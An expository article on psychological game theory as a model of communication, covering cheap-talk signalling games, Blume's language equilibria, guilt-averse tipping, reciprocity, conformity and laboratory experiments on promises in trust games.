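# Psychological game theory as a model of communication: payoffs from beliefs and from language habits

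## What does ordinary game theory say about talk, and what does it leave out?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In psychological game theory, a branch of the field, people can also gain or lose from what someone believes. For example, a speaker may hate to disappoint a listener, even if the disappointment has no further consequences. Researchers have applied psychological game theory to promises, lies, politeness and word choice. It grew out of a simpler account of talk, which needs only a few terms.

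The players in a game are the people who choose. A strategy is a player's complete plan, with an instruction for every situation in which that player may have to act. A payoff is a single number that sums up everything a player cares about in an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together but haven't agreed whether to go to Luigi's or Fabio's. They don't mind which, so each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If both go to Luigi's, neither could do better by going to Fabio's alone. This makes the pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both going to Fabio's is a Nash equilibrium too. The definition covers only whether an arrangement is stable once people are in it. It doesn't explain how the two diners come to choose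 the same restaurant, and explaining how people reach an equilibrium is most of the problem for language.

### Signalling games and cheap talk

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that giving a word its meaning is the same kind of problem as choosing the restaurant. In his example, the sexton of Old North Church can see whether the British soldiers are staying at home, setting out by land or setting out by sea. He hangs no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry. Paul Revere sees how many there are and then goes home, warns the countryside of an attack by land, or warns it of an attack by sea. In their survey of theory and experiments, *Strategic Information Transmission*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) give both men a payoff of 8 if Revere's action fits what the soldiers are doing and 0 if it does not. The sexton's strategy matches a number of lanterns to each situation, and Revere's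 matches an action to each number of lanterns. Lewis called a pair of strategies that always produces the right action a signalling system.

A signalling game is any game of this shape, in which one player knows something, sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Hasida, in *Issues in Communication Game*, writes a player's expected payoff as a sum over every fact t, message m and action a:

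Σ P(t) × S(m | t) × R(a | m) × U(t, m, a)

Here P(t) is the probability of the fact t, S(m | t) is the probability that the speaker sends m when t is true, R(a | m) is the probability that the listener does a after receiving m, and U is the player's payoff from that combination. The strategies S and R form an equilibrium when each maximizes its player's sum, given the other strategy.

Talk is cheap when U does not depend on m. The message binds no one and affects payoffs only through the action that follows. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can still convey information. In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco, an employer, has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill. If Sally wants only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can learn her ability by asking. If she wants the demanding job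 whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing. An applicant who wants to exaggerate only a little can convey rough but not exact information.

So far the obstacle has been a conflict of interest. Words raise a different difficulty, which is easiest to see when the players' interests don't conflict at all.

### Two cups and two words

In a reference game, a speaker sends a message so that a listener can pick the right object from a small set of objects, called the candidates. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, used games like this to test a model in which speakers try to be informative and listeners infer from the message which object the speaker had in mind.

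Take two candidates, a white cup (A) and a cream cup (B). The speaker wants one of them, and the listener has no idea which; either is equally likely. She may say one word, "white" or "pale", and he then hands her a cup. Both are pleased if it is the right one, and neither gets anything out of it otherwise. The speaker has four possible strategies, since she can use either word for either cup, and the listener has four as well. Among the pairs that make a Nash equilibrium are these:

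| The speaker says | The listener hands over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "white" for A, "pale" for B | A on "white", B on "pale" | always the right cup |
| "pale" for A, "white" for B | B on "white", A on "pale" | always the right cup |
| "white" for either cup | A, whatever he hears | the right cup half the time |

Whether the words have their usual meanings or reversed ones, a speaker or listener who switches alone gets the wrong cup. If the speaker always says "white", the listener has no reason to pay attention to her, and because he ignores her, she has no reason to say anything else. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

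Both players do better with either informative pair than with babbling, so one might hope that sensible people would at least avoid babbling. The payoffs are the same whether words have their ordinary English meanings or the opposite ones. In Farrell and Rabin's example of the same point, Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco understood the code.

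Stricter definitions of equilibrium do not help. Many of them work by asking what a listener would believe on hearing a message that nobody was expected to send. Blume and colleagues explain that this fails for cheap talk because any result that an equilibrium produces can also come from an equilibrium in which the speaker uses every available message, so no message is unexpected. A babbler who picks her word by tossing a coin is an example. Pure reasoning about the situation does not help either. The most ambitious attempt to pick one equilibrium this way is John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would have the two diners each choose a restaurant at random.

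With practice, people can learn to communicate using messages that have no agreed meaning. Blume and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which groups of six senders and six receivers, paired afresh each round, had to communicate one of two facts using the messages A and B, which started with no meaning. A correct action gave each member of the pair a 70% chance of winning a dollar. Pairs succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, no better than guessing, but 74% by the tenth and 95% by the twentieth. In the last round, 11 of the 15 groups made no mistakes. The players could see how others had used the messages in earlier rounds, and they learned much more slowly in versions without that record. In theoretical models of evolution in such games, a population also often ends up with a signalling system, but which one depends on accidents at the start.

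It seems unlikely that anyone asked for the "white" cup would begin at 48%. English speakers already have shared meanings for their words, while the players in this experiment had to create theirs.

### What the payoffs omit

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd for people who share a language. They argue that real listeners start from the usual meaning of what they hear, then decide whether to believe it by asking why the speaker would want them to. That usual meaning is not part of the formula for expected payoff. The word "white" had an established use before the speaker wanted a cup, but in Lewis's game it is an arbitrary signal, just as a lantern would be.

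Ordinary game theory also leaves out the possibility that a speaker cares about beliefs for their own sake. Sally cares what Rayco thinks of her ability only because Rayco will act on it. Once the job is settled, she doesn't care whether Rayco thinks her gifted, honest or a fraud. Farrell and Rabin remark in a footnote that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, but continue with what they call "ruthless economic Sally". Blume and colleagues also openly set aside psychological and moral motives, while quoting Adam Smith on the shame that naturally falls on a liar. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of incentives in a laboratory. But an account of promises, apologies or insults that omits these motives leaves out most of the subject, because people care what others expect of them and think of them, whatever happens next. Psychological game theory adds payoffs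 that change with beliefs even when all the actions stay the same.

Hasida raised both points in a paper about pronouns. In "Fred scolded Max. He was angry with the man," readers take "he" to be Fred, though the grammar also allows Max. The speaker wants to refer to Fred with probability P₁ and to Max with probability P₂, and P₁ is larger because Fred was the subject of the first sentence. Using "he" has payoff U₁, and using "the man" has a smaller payoff, U₂, because it takes more effort. The average payoff is P₁U₁ + P₂U₂ if "he" means Fred and "the man" means Max, and P₁U₂ + P₂U₁ if the two are swapped. The difference is (P₁ − P₂)(U₁ − U₂), which is positive, so both players prefer the reading that people actually choose. Hasida conjectured that speakers of natural languages generally settle on an equilibrium when no other equilibrium would be better for everyone.

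The argument does not carry over to the cups, because they are equally likely and so the difference is zero. "White" is also no harder to say than "pale". To favour ordinary English, the payoff would have to depend on which word is paired with which cup, which Hasida's more general formulation allows. Hasida also noted that if people want not only a correct guess but also for each to believe that the other has understood, and so on, then their payoffs must depend on their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

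### Bringing a language into the game

Game theorists have mostly used established meanings to choose among equilibria, without changing the payoffs. Joseph Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) began this approach. It assumes that speakers can always say something new that the listener will understand but need not believe. The listener should believe a new message if the speakers it describes are exactly those who would gain from being believed. This test rules out babbling in the cups example. If the listener always hands over A, only a speaker who wants B gains by saying "the cream one, please", so he should believe her. But the test doesn't rule out reversed English, because everyone already gets the right cup and has no reason to say anything new.

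Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, goes further and predicts which words people will use. Blume starts from a fixed language that assigns each message the action a listener would take if he read it at face value. The speaker works out her best reply to that listener, then the listener's best reply to her, and so on, dropping unused messages, until the replies stop changing. Blume calls the result a language equilibrium. Suppose speaker and listener want the same thing, and "white" means A and "pale" means B. The speaker's best reply is to use the words that way, the listener has no reason to change, and the reasoning stops at once. Blume proves that when speaker and listener share both interests and a language with a message for every action, they always get the best possible result and words keep their given meaning.

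When the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, messages can lose their face-value meaning. One of Blume's examples has two equally likely types of speaker. The first wants the listener to recognise her type, and the second would rather he took a safe middle course. If both types speak literally, the second asks for the safe course. But that request reveals her type, and the listener responds with the action she likes least, so she does better to copy the first type's message. Once both types send that message, the listener can't tell them apart and takes the safe course, even though the message asks for a different action.

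The cups raise a different problem. "Pale" describes a white cup as well as a cream one, but a language that assigns a single action to each message can link the word to only one of them. If it assigns both words to A, the speaker has no way to ask for B, and Blume's procedure ends in babbling. English speakers would do better. A natural remedy is to describe a word's established use with probabilities, so that "pale" can mean one cup more often than the other.

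Blume has also studied what happens when people are unsure how much of a language they share. Communication can still succeed completely if the speaker knows how the listener will take her words, but it may fail if only the listener knows how to translate them. Blume, Noussair and Ye (2024), in *Fragile meaning*, studied such doubts in the laboratory by making it uncertain which meaningful messages were available. Limits on language can also help people. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, gives conditions under which limits on what people can say and understand let them coordinate in ways that no mixture of Nash equilibria would allow.

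### Habit and reasoning

All this relies on a distinction between how people usually use and understand a word and how they do so on a particular occasion. Prior language habits are the long-run part. They describe how likely a speaker is to use each word for each object, and how likely a listener is to pick each object on hearing each word, before either has thought about the situation. These habits come from many past conversations, so one more hardly changes them. Pragmatic reasoning is the short-run part. Speakers and listeners use the context and each other's likely reasoning to work out what the speaker means or how the listener will interpret their words.

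Suppose a speaker asks for the "pale" cup, and the listener has a white cup and a cream cup in front of him. Either fits the word, but he reaches for the cream one because she would have said "white" if she had wanted the other. If the cups were white and red instead, he would reach for the white one, even though the word and the language habits behind it are the same.

Paul Grice gave the classic account of such reasoning. He treated conversation as rational cooperation, in which people say what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that point and assume that others do the same. A listener can then infer what the speaker meant from what she said and from what she could have said but didn't.

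Opinions differ on how far reasoning could do without habit. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, hold that understanding takes more than fixed conventions. The philosopher Donald Davidson went much further and called knowledge of conventions a "practical crutch", which interpreters could in theory have managed without from the start. Blume proves that two people with no shared language cannot communicate anything on a single occasion, even if their interests agree perfectly. But Blume's view is closer to Davidson's than it seems, because Blume grants that the same two people could reach an understanding through repeated dealings, as the players with their A's and B's did over twenty rounds. Someone who wants a cup right now has only one word and one try, so they have to rely on existing habits.

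## How can a payoff depend on what people believe?

A passenger takes a taxi from an airport abroad and has to decide how much to tip. She will never see the driver again, and he has no decision to make. She likes to keep her money, but she feels guilty if she gives him less than he expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, use this example to introduce the theory. They write the passenger's payoff as

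(M − t) − θ × max(τ − t, 0)

Here M is the money in her wallet, t is the tip in whole dollars, and τ (tau) is the tip the driver expects. Her money payoff is M − t. The rest of the formula is guilt, which is zero if the tip is at least τ. The number θ (theta) measures her sensitivity to guilt as the number of dollars she would give up to spare him one dollar of disappointment.

Suppose she has 10 dollars, he expects 4, and θ is 2.

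| Tip | Money left | Guilt | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Her best tip is 4. If he expected 7, a tip of 4 would give her 6 − 6 = 0, and she would do better to tip 7 and end up with 3. As long as her tip is below what he expects, each extra dollar costs her a dollar and spares her θ dollars' worth of guilt. So she tips τ if θ is greater than 1, and nothing if it is less than 1.

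Ordinary game theory can represent generosity. If a passenger is glad when drivers earn more, her payoff can rise with the tip t up to a point, but her best tip doesn't depend on what the driver expects. The guilty passenger has a belief-dependent payoff. She tips 4 dollars in both cases above, but her payoff is 6 in one and 0 in the other because the driver expected a different amount in each.

She cannot see what tip he expects, so she has to act on a second-order belief, a belief about what another person believes. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to expect 2 dollars or 6. With θ = 2, every tip from 2 to 6 gives her an average payoff of 4, because each extra dollar has a half chance of sparing her guilt worth 2 dollars. With θ = 3, she tips 6, which avoids guilt whichever amount he expects.

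Suppose that the driver's expectation is correct, perhaps because he has driven many passengers like her, so that τ and t are equal. When θ exceeds 1, every tip from 0 to M is an equilibrium. If he expects nothing, she gives nothing and feels no guilt, and if he expects all 10 dollars, she gives him all 10. For a passenger who cared only about money, the only equilibrium would be a tip of 0. The same person may therefore tip lavishly in one country and not at all in another. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that the top of the range is hard to believe, since a passenger might find it obnoxious for a driver to expect all her money, and enjoy giving him nothing.

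### The formal definition

The economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti founded the theory in 1989. Their definition starts from the fact that beliefs come in levels. A first-order belief is about what the other players will do. A second-order belief is about what they will do and what they believe, and so on upwards. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, restate the levels for a player i as

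B¹ᵢ = Δ(Σ₋ᵢ)

Bᵏ⁺¹ᵢ = Δ(Σ₋ᵢ × B¹₋ᵢ × … × Bᵏ₋ᵢ)

Σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i, and Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over a set X. Each level repeats what the lower ones contain, so the levels have to agree. If someone's second-order belief gives a 70% chance of rain dances next door, her first-order belief must also give it 70%. Players must also believe that the others' beliefs agree in this way, that the others believe the same of them, and so on. A complete set of levels that meets these conditions is a belief hierarchy, written bᵢ.

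In a normal-form psychological game, each player i has a set of actions and a payoff uᵢ(bᵢ, a). The payoff may depend on the player's belief hierarchy bᵢ as well as on the actions a that everyone takes. "Normal-form" means that all the players choose once and at the same time. If no player's payoff depends on bᵢ, the game is an ordinary game.

A psychological equilibrium is a set of strategies σ together with a set of beliefs b such that

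- b = β(σ), where β(σ) stands for the beliefs of people who are all certain that everyone follows σ, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on;
- uᵢ(bᵢ, σ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every other strategy σ′ᵢ that i could use.

Beliefs match what people do, and nobody gains by doing something else. The same bᵢ appears on both sides of the inequality, so when the passenger considers tipping 3 instead of 4, she compares the two tips while the driver still expects 4. Her choice can't change what he already expected. If his expectation fell along with her tip, she would never feel guilty and would always tip nothing. She would be happiest in an equilibrium where drivers expect nothing, but she can't bring that about by tipping less.

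Another example from 1989 shows how expectations can keep people in a worse outcome. A man must act boldly or timidly in front of a friend. He would rather be timid, unless his friend expects him to be bold. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) gives his payoffs as 2 − q for being bold and 3(1 − q) for being timid, where q is the probability he thinks his friend assigns to his being bold. Timidity is better if q is below one half. There are three equilibria. In the first, he is timid and everyone expects it, which gives him 3. In the second, he is bold and everyone expects it, which gives him 1. In the third, he chooses at random with equal chances, which gives him 1.5. In an ordinary game where only one person has a choice, two equilibria cannot have different payoffs, because that person would take the better one. In the bold equilibrium here, the man would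 be better off if his friend expected him to be timid, but he prefers to be bold because his friend expects boldness.

### Beliefs that change during play

In the 1989 framework, a player's payoff could depend only on that player's own beliefs, so the passenger's guilt had to depend on what she thought the driver expected, not on what he actually expected. Both versions lead her to choose the same tip. More seriously, only beliefs held before play began could affect payoffs. In *Dynamic Psychological Games* (2009), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg removed both restrictions and also let payoffs depend on a player's own plans.

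A game of trust, which the two economists' survey also discusses, shows why it matters that beliefs can change. Ann can keep 5 dollars or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 10 dollars each, or grab, which gives him 14 and her nothing. Bob feels guilty for disappointing her, so his payoff from grabbing is 14 minus θ times the amount she expected, where θ measures how strongly he feels guilt. Before she moves, he may have no idea what she expects. But if she trusts him and cares only about money, she must expect at least 5 dollars, because she could have kept 5 for certain. Grabbing is then worth at most 14 − 5θ to him. If θ is above 4/5, that is less than 10, so he shares. If Ann can work this out too, she trusts him. Bob learns about her expectations from her choice, and this changes his payoff from grabbing. In the 1989 equilibrium, players never revise their views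 of what others think, so Bob would learn nothing from her choice.

Feelings such as disappointment depend on a player's own plans. Suppose someone can take 70 cents or bet on a coin toss that pays 2 dollars or nothing, and suppose each dollar by which she falls short of her expectation hurts as much as losing a dollar. If she plans to take the 70 cents, she expects 70 cents. Switching to the bet would give her 1 dollar on average, minus an average of 35 cents for the disappointment of losing half the time. That leaves 65 cents, so she sticks to her plan. If she plans to bet, she expects 1 dollar, and the bet is worth 50 cents to her after disappointment. Switching to the 70 cents would leave her 30 cents short of her expectation, which makes it worth only 40 cents, so she sticks to this plan too, even though it gives her 50 cents and the other plan would give her 70.

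Sometimes she would abandon any definite plan she made. Suppose the safe sum is 50 cents, and she minds only disappointments of more than 50 cents, but minds the excess four times as much as before. If she plans to play safe, losing the bet wouldn't disappoint her enough to matter, so the bet is worth a dollar to her on average and she switches to it. If she plans to bet, the bet is worth nothing to her on average, while the safe sum is still worth 50 cents, so she switches back.

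Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, separated what people plan from what they do. In the 2009 version, when Bob sees that Ann has trusted him, he assumes she meant to. The 2019 version allows for mistakes. If Ann meant to keep her money and trusted Bob by mistake, she expected 5 dollars all along, whatever she thinks of his character, and his guilt should be measured from that amount. The distinction matters for any motive that responds to intentions, since people react differently to an insult than to a clumsy remark. The 2019 paper also added time, so anger can cool in a model from one period to the next.

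The earlier framework let payoffs depend on beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, without limit. Battigalli and colleagues simplified this by letting payoffs depend only on first-order beliefs, one's own and other people's. To choose well, players then need nothing higher than second-order beliefs, which are their estimates of other people's first-order beliefs. Few known motives fall outside this framework. One exception is the fear of blame, because Bob may worry about what Ann thinks he thought she expected. The final version of the survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2022), uses the simpler framework to cover emotions, reciprocity, self-esteem and the wish to be well thought of.

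### What stops working

Several familiar facts about games depend on each outcome having a fixed payoff. The 1989 paper opens with a woman who can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. In equilibrium she can't plan to send flowers, because he would expect them and she would then prefer to send chocolates. A plan to send chocolates fails for the same reason, so the only equilibrium is for her to choose at random with equal chances. If each gift had a fixed payoff for her, one payoff would be at least as large as the other, and she could settle on that gift. No set of fixed payoffs can therefore describe her preferences.

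Backward induction is the usual way to solve a game in which people move in turn and see each other's moves. It starts with the last mover, finds the best action at each possible ending, and works back to the start. This method also fails in an example from Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger's 2004 theory of reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Ann can leave herself and Bob with 5 dollars each or let him decide. If he decides, he can take, which gives him 9 and her 1, or give, which gives him 1 and her 9.

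The theory measures a person's kindness as the amount she expects the other to get, minus the midpoint between the least and the most she could have let him have. If Ann thinks Bob will take with probability p, she expects him to get 1 + 8p dollars if she lets him decide and 5 if she doesn't. Her kindness in letting him decide is half the difference, 4p − 2. Bob's kindness is −4 if he takes and +4 if he gives. His payoff is his money plus θ times the product of the two kindnesses.

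With θ = 2, the results are:

| What Ann expected | Bob's payoff if he takes | Bob's payoff if he gives |
|---|---|---|
| that he would take (p = 1) | −7 | 17 |
| that he would give (p = 0) | 25 | −15 |

If Ann gave Bob the choice while sure that he would take, she was being generous and he wants to repay her, but if she was counting on his gift, she was being greedy and he wants to punish her. Bob moves last and knows everything that has happened, yet his choice still depends on what he thinks Ann expected. If he had a definite plan and she correctly foresaw it, he would want to do the opposite. He is indifferent only if p is 5/8, so in equilibrium he plans to take with that probability. Ordinary finite games in which players see every earlier move always have an equilibrium in which no one randomizes.

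It can even matter what people find out after the last move. Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity has people who differ in how bright they like their clothes. Each has a favourite brightness t, spread evenly between 0 and 2, and chooses a brightness c to wear. Onlookers see the clothes and form an estimate t̂ of the wearer's taste. The wearer's payoff in the version Battigalli and Dufwenberg use is

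−(t − c)² − (1 − t̂)²

People get a lower payoff when they wear what they don't like, and also when onlookers, who take no action themselves, think their tastes are far from the fashionable value of 1.

Suppose a woman's favourite is 1.6, everyone wears 1, and onlookers assume that anybody who doesn't must have the most extreme taste, 0 or 2. If she conforms, they put her taste at the average, 1, and her payoff is −0.36. If she wears her favourite, it is −1. Even people with extreme tastes gain nothing by dressing differently, so everyone wears 1. Now suppose that everybody's true taste will become known afterwards. She loses 0.36 for her taste whatever she wears, so conforming would only lower her payoff by another 0.36. She wears 1.6, and everyone else wears their favourite too. People have the same clothes to choose from in both versions, and only what the onlookers will later know has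 changed. Ordinary game theory leaves this out because it can never affect a prediction there.

Complete conformity also requires onlookers to be harsh. If they took every outfit at face value, the same woman could wear 1.3 and lose only 0.09 for discomfort and 0.09 for reputation. She would lose more by wearing 1, so she would abandon the uniform.

### Payoffs written in a formal language

So far, beliefs have been probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, but people often seem to think more coarsely and either expect something or don't. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) allows for this. A modeller first chooses a set of statements, such as "Bob proposes" and "Alice believes that Bob will propose". A situation is a complete and consistent list of the statements that are true, and a payoff is a number attached to a situation. If Bob wants his proposal to be a surprise,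 he gets 1 for proposing when Alice doesn't expect it, 1 for waiting when she does, and 0 otherwise. Players can prefer one state of affairs to another only if the chosen statements can express the difference. The game is an ordinary one if the statements mention only actions, and a psychological game if they also mention beliefs.

A game can have no equilibrium, even if players may choose at random, when payoffs jump as a player's belief goes from "not quite sure" to "sure". The 1989 analysis avoided this by assuming that payoffs change continuously with beliefs. In an example from Bjorndahl and colleagues, two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other 0. But both hate to confirm low expectations, so anyone who defects when the other was certain of it gets −1 instead. If Alice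 cooperates with any positive probability in equilibrium, Bob is not certain that she will defect, so the usual payoffs apply and she would do better to defect for certain. But if she is certain to defect, Bob is sure of it, and she would do better to cooperate.

Here, "language" means the logician's set of formulas for describing the game, so neither Alice nor Bob has to say anything. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, use a similar phrase mostly for the wording in which an experimenter presents the options. In the ultimatum game, one person offers a share of some money and the other can refuse, in which case both get nothing. People refuse more often when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The money is identical, so payoffs based on outcomes alone can't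 explain the difference. It seems to come from what people think is the right thing to do. Neither kind of theory is about how a listener works out which cup a speaker means by "pale".

### Must beliefs be correct?

A psychological equilibrium requires every player to have correct beliefs about the others. Battigalli and Dufwenberg think economists assume this far too readily, and they have become more critical of the assumption over the years. If people meet only once, it is not obvious how they would come to hold correct beliefs about each other's beliefs.

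For such cases they prefer rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could sensibly choose it while believing that the others are sensible, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. Players don't have to be right about what the others will do or believe. Alice and Bob's game of cooperation has no equilibrium, but all its strategies are rationalizable. Alice can cooperate because she thinks Bob is certain she will defect, even if he isn't.

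Even this weaker test can rule out every strategy. Bjorndahl and colleagues imagine a Bob who will propose only if Alice doesn't suspect that he will, doesn't suspect that he thinks she does, and so on without end. Suppose Alice has no suspicion at any level. Then she is sure he won't propose. But a sensible Bob would hold back only if he thought she might suspect something, and if she realises that, she has a suspicion. So she must suspect a proposal, and must therefore think that a sensible Bob might make one. But he would propose only if he could believe she had no suspicion, and the first step showed that she must have one. This contradiction arises because the list of conditions is endless. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that some strategy is always rationalizable if each player's payoff depends on a finite number of statements.

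When people play the same game repeatedly, Battigalli and colleagues recommend using self-confirming equilibrium instead, in which people may hold false beliefs as long as nothing they see contradicts them. For example, half of all taxi passengers might believe that drivers expect a tip of 2 dollars and the other half that they expect 6, and each passenger tips accordingly. Drivers learn to expect 4 on average. Both groups of passengers are wrong, but nothing corrects them because they see only their own tips, not what drivers expect. This could continue for years, even though it is not a psychological equilibrium.

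In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, players can differ in type (their characteristics and beliefs), and each type has an intended action that others can have beliefs about. In equilibrium, no player wants to depart from their intended action. A woman who likes to surprise people can then have a settled intention after all, if she is sure that the other person has mistaken her for a type who would do the opposite. The psychological equilibria of 1989 are the special case in which all types of a player intend the same action.

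### Finding equilibria by computer

Kwiatkowska and colleagues solve a small psychological game by hand to illustrate the definitions. The game, another example from 1989, is about confidence. An author submits a proposal, which goes to one of two reviewers with equal probability. The stern reviewer always rejects. The other is more willing to accept when the author is more confident, because he gets 6 times the chance of success the author expects if he accepts, and 1 if he rejects.

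Let x be the probability that this lenient reviewer accepts. The author's chance of success is then x/2, so accepting gives the reviewer a payoff of 3x, and he is willing to accept if 3x is at least 1. There are three equilibria, with x equal to 0, 1/3 or 1. An author with high hopes is very happy if she succeeds and very unhappy if she fails, and her payoffs in the three equilibria are 0, −8/9 and −1. She does worst when x is 1, even though her proposal then has its best chance, because there is still a one-half chance that the stern reviewer will reject it.

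For larger games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote what they believe is the first software of its kind, as an extension of PRISM-games, a program that checks the behaviour of systems with several decision-makers. It goes through every combination of actions that the players might use with positive probability and solves a set of equations and inequalities for each one. With two players and ten actions each, there are more than a million combinations. Ordinary games have as many combinations, but beliefs make each one harder to solve. In an ordinary game where only one player acts and she is indifferent between her actions, she can always reach the highest total payoff without randomizing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a psychological game in which such a player has to choose one action with probability 0.45 to reach the highest total. The program therefore has to search a continuous range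 of probabilities, whereas in the ordinary game it would only have to compare two numbers.

For games with several stages, they use backward induction, but only where payoffs depend on beliefs about moves made at the current stage. They had to treat the ultimatum game as if both people moved at once, because the responder's reaction would otherwise depend on beliefs about an earlier move. Bob's guilt after Ann has trusted him raises the same difficulty. They leave the more general 2009 method to future work.

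### Can such a theory explain anything at all?

If every tip from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium, no tip in that range can by itself count against the model. We can always explain a tip of 7 by saying that the driver must have expected 7. A passenger's choice also doesn't show how much guilt they feel. A passenger who tips nothing may feel no guilt, or may feel a great deal but think that the driver expects nothing. Some economists hold that a theory should use only what people's choices reveal, and they reject belief-dependent payoffs for this reason.

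Battigalli and Dufwenberg answer that psychological game theory, like ordinary game theory, is a framework for building models, and that it is the models that must be tested. A specific model can indeed be tested. Once the guilt formula is fixed, it implies that a passenger tips either nothing or what she thinks the driver expects. If she is convinced that he expects 4 and still tips 6, the formula is wrong about her. But the prediction requires a value for her belief, and equilibrium alone doesn't supply one here, so showing only that some equilibrium fits the data shows very little.

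One way to learn what people believe is to ask them. In 2000, Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy had people in the driver's position guess how much they would receive, had people in the passenger's position guess that guess, and rewarded both for accuracy. If the guilt model is right, people who think the other expects more should give more. Most later experiments on guilt, though not all, have found this link. But people who have decided to be generous for other reasons may assume that others expected it, in which case the choice causes the belief.

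Tore Ellingsen and colleagues got round this by changing the beliefs themselves. Before the person in the passenger's position chose, they told her what the other person had guessed. They did not tell the guessers that their guesses would be passed on, since a driver who knew would have good reason to overstate the guess. The person choosing knew that the guessers had not been told, and critics object that she might then wonder what the experimenters were keeping from her.

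Experimenters can test some models without asking people what they believe. Bernheim's model, for example, predicts that people will dress alike when their tastes stay private and differently when their tastes will be revealed, so an experimenter can change what onlookers learn and watch what people wear.

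## Do people keep promises and tell the truth because of what others believe?

Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one thinks they expect. In the game of trust, a guilt-averse Bob shares the money only if he thinks Ann expects enough from him. On this account, a promise works by raising the listener's expectation. If Bob tells Ann beforehand that he will share, and she believes him, grabbing the money will disappoint her more than if he had said nothing, so he has a stronger reason to share.

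According to the commitment account, people dislike breaking their word, so Bob would feel bound by his promise even if Ann had never believed it. Both accounts predict that people who make promises will mostly keep them. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to change what people have promised without changing what their listeners expect, or the other way round.

### Promises and guilt in the laboratory

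In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students play the trust game for money. Bob can still keep 14 dollars and leave Ann nothing, but his alternative is now to roll a die rather than share. If he rolls, he gets 10 dollars whatever the result, and Ann gets 12 unless the die shows a one, which leaves her with nothing. On average, a roll gives her 10 dollars. If Ann gets nothing, she never learns whether Bob kept the money or rolled a one.

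Let τ be the probability that, in Bob's view, Ann gives to his rolling. He then thinks she expects 10τ dollars, and his payoff from not rolling is

14 − θ × 10τ

where θ is again his sensitivity to guilt. Suppose θ is 0.6. If τ is 0.5, not rolling is worth 11 to him, which beats the 10 he gets from rolling. If a promise raises τ to 0.7, not rolling is worth only 9.8, so he rolls. Ann can work this out too, which gives her a reason to believe the promise. If both cared only about money, Bob would keep the 14 dollars whatever he had said, and Ann would stay out.

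In one version of the experiment nobody could send messages. In another, each Bob could write whatever he liked to Ann before she chose.

| | No messages | Bob could write |
|---|---|---|
| Ann joined in | 56% | 74% |
| Bob rolled | 44% | 67% |
| Both | 20% | 50% |

Messages also raised the share of Bobs who rolled, from 25% to 49%, when staying out paid 7 dollars each instead of 5, which made joining less attractive. When only Ann could write, messages made no significant difference, and 39% of Bobs rolled.

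Across the two versions in which Bob could write, 79% of the Bobs who made a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who didn't. The chance to write also raised the overall share of Bobs who rolled from 34% to 57%. Trustworthy people may be more likely to promise, but that alone would not have changed the overall share.

After everyone had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg paid the Bobs for correctly guessing what the Anns expected. In the 5-dollar version where Bob could write, those who rolled guessed that the Anns put the chance of rolling at 73% on average, and those who didn't roll guessed 45%. Bobs who rolled made higher guesses in all five versions of the experiment, as guilt aversion predicts. However, the gap was much smaller between Bobs who promised, who guessed 63% on average, and the others, who guessed 55%. Such a small gap could explain the jump from 33% to 79% only if a great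 many Bobs were close to the point where a little more guilt would make them roll. Otherwise, something else about promising must matter too.

Speakers may have a fixed aversion to lying, whatever the listener believes. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against this explanation. Such an aversion gives Bob no reason to act on what he thinks Ann expects, and it can't explain why anyone rolls when there are no messages and so no lies. It would also make bluffing at poker unpleasant, whereas a guilt-averse player can bluff happily because nobody at the table expects the truth. They also compared Bobs who could write with Bobs who could only read a message from Ann. Among Bobs with the same guess about Ann's expectations, those who could write were no more likely to roll. But the comparison involved only 88 people and could easily have missed a moderate aversion to lying.

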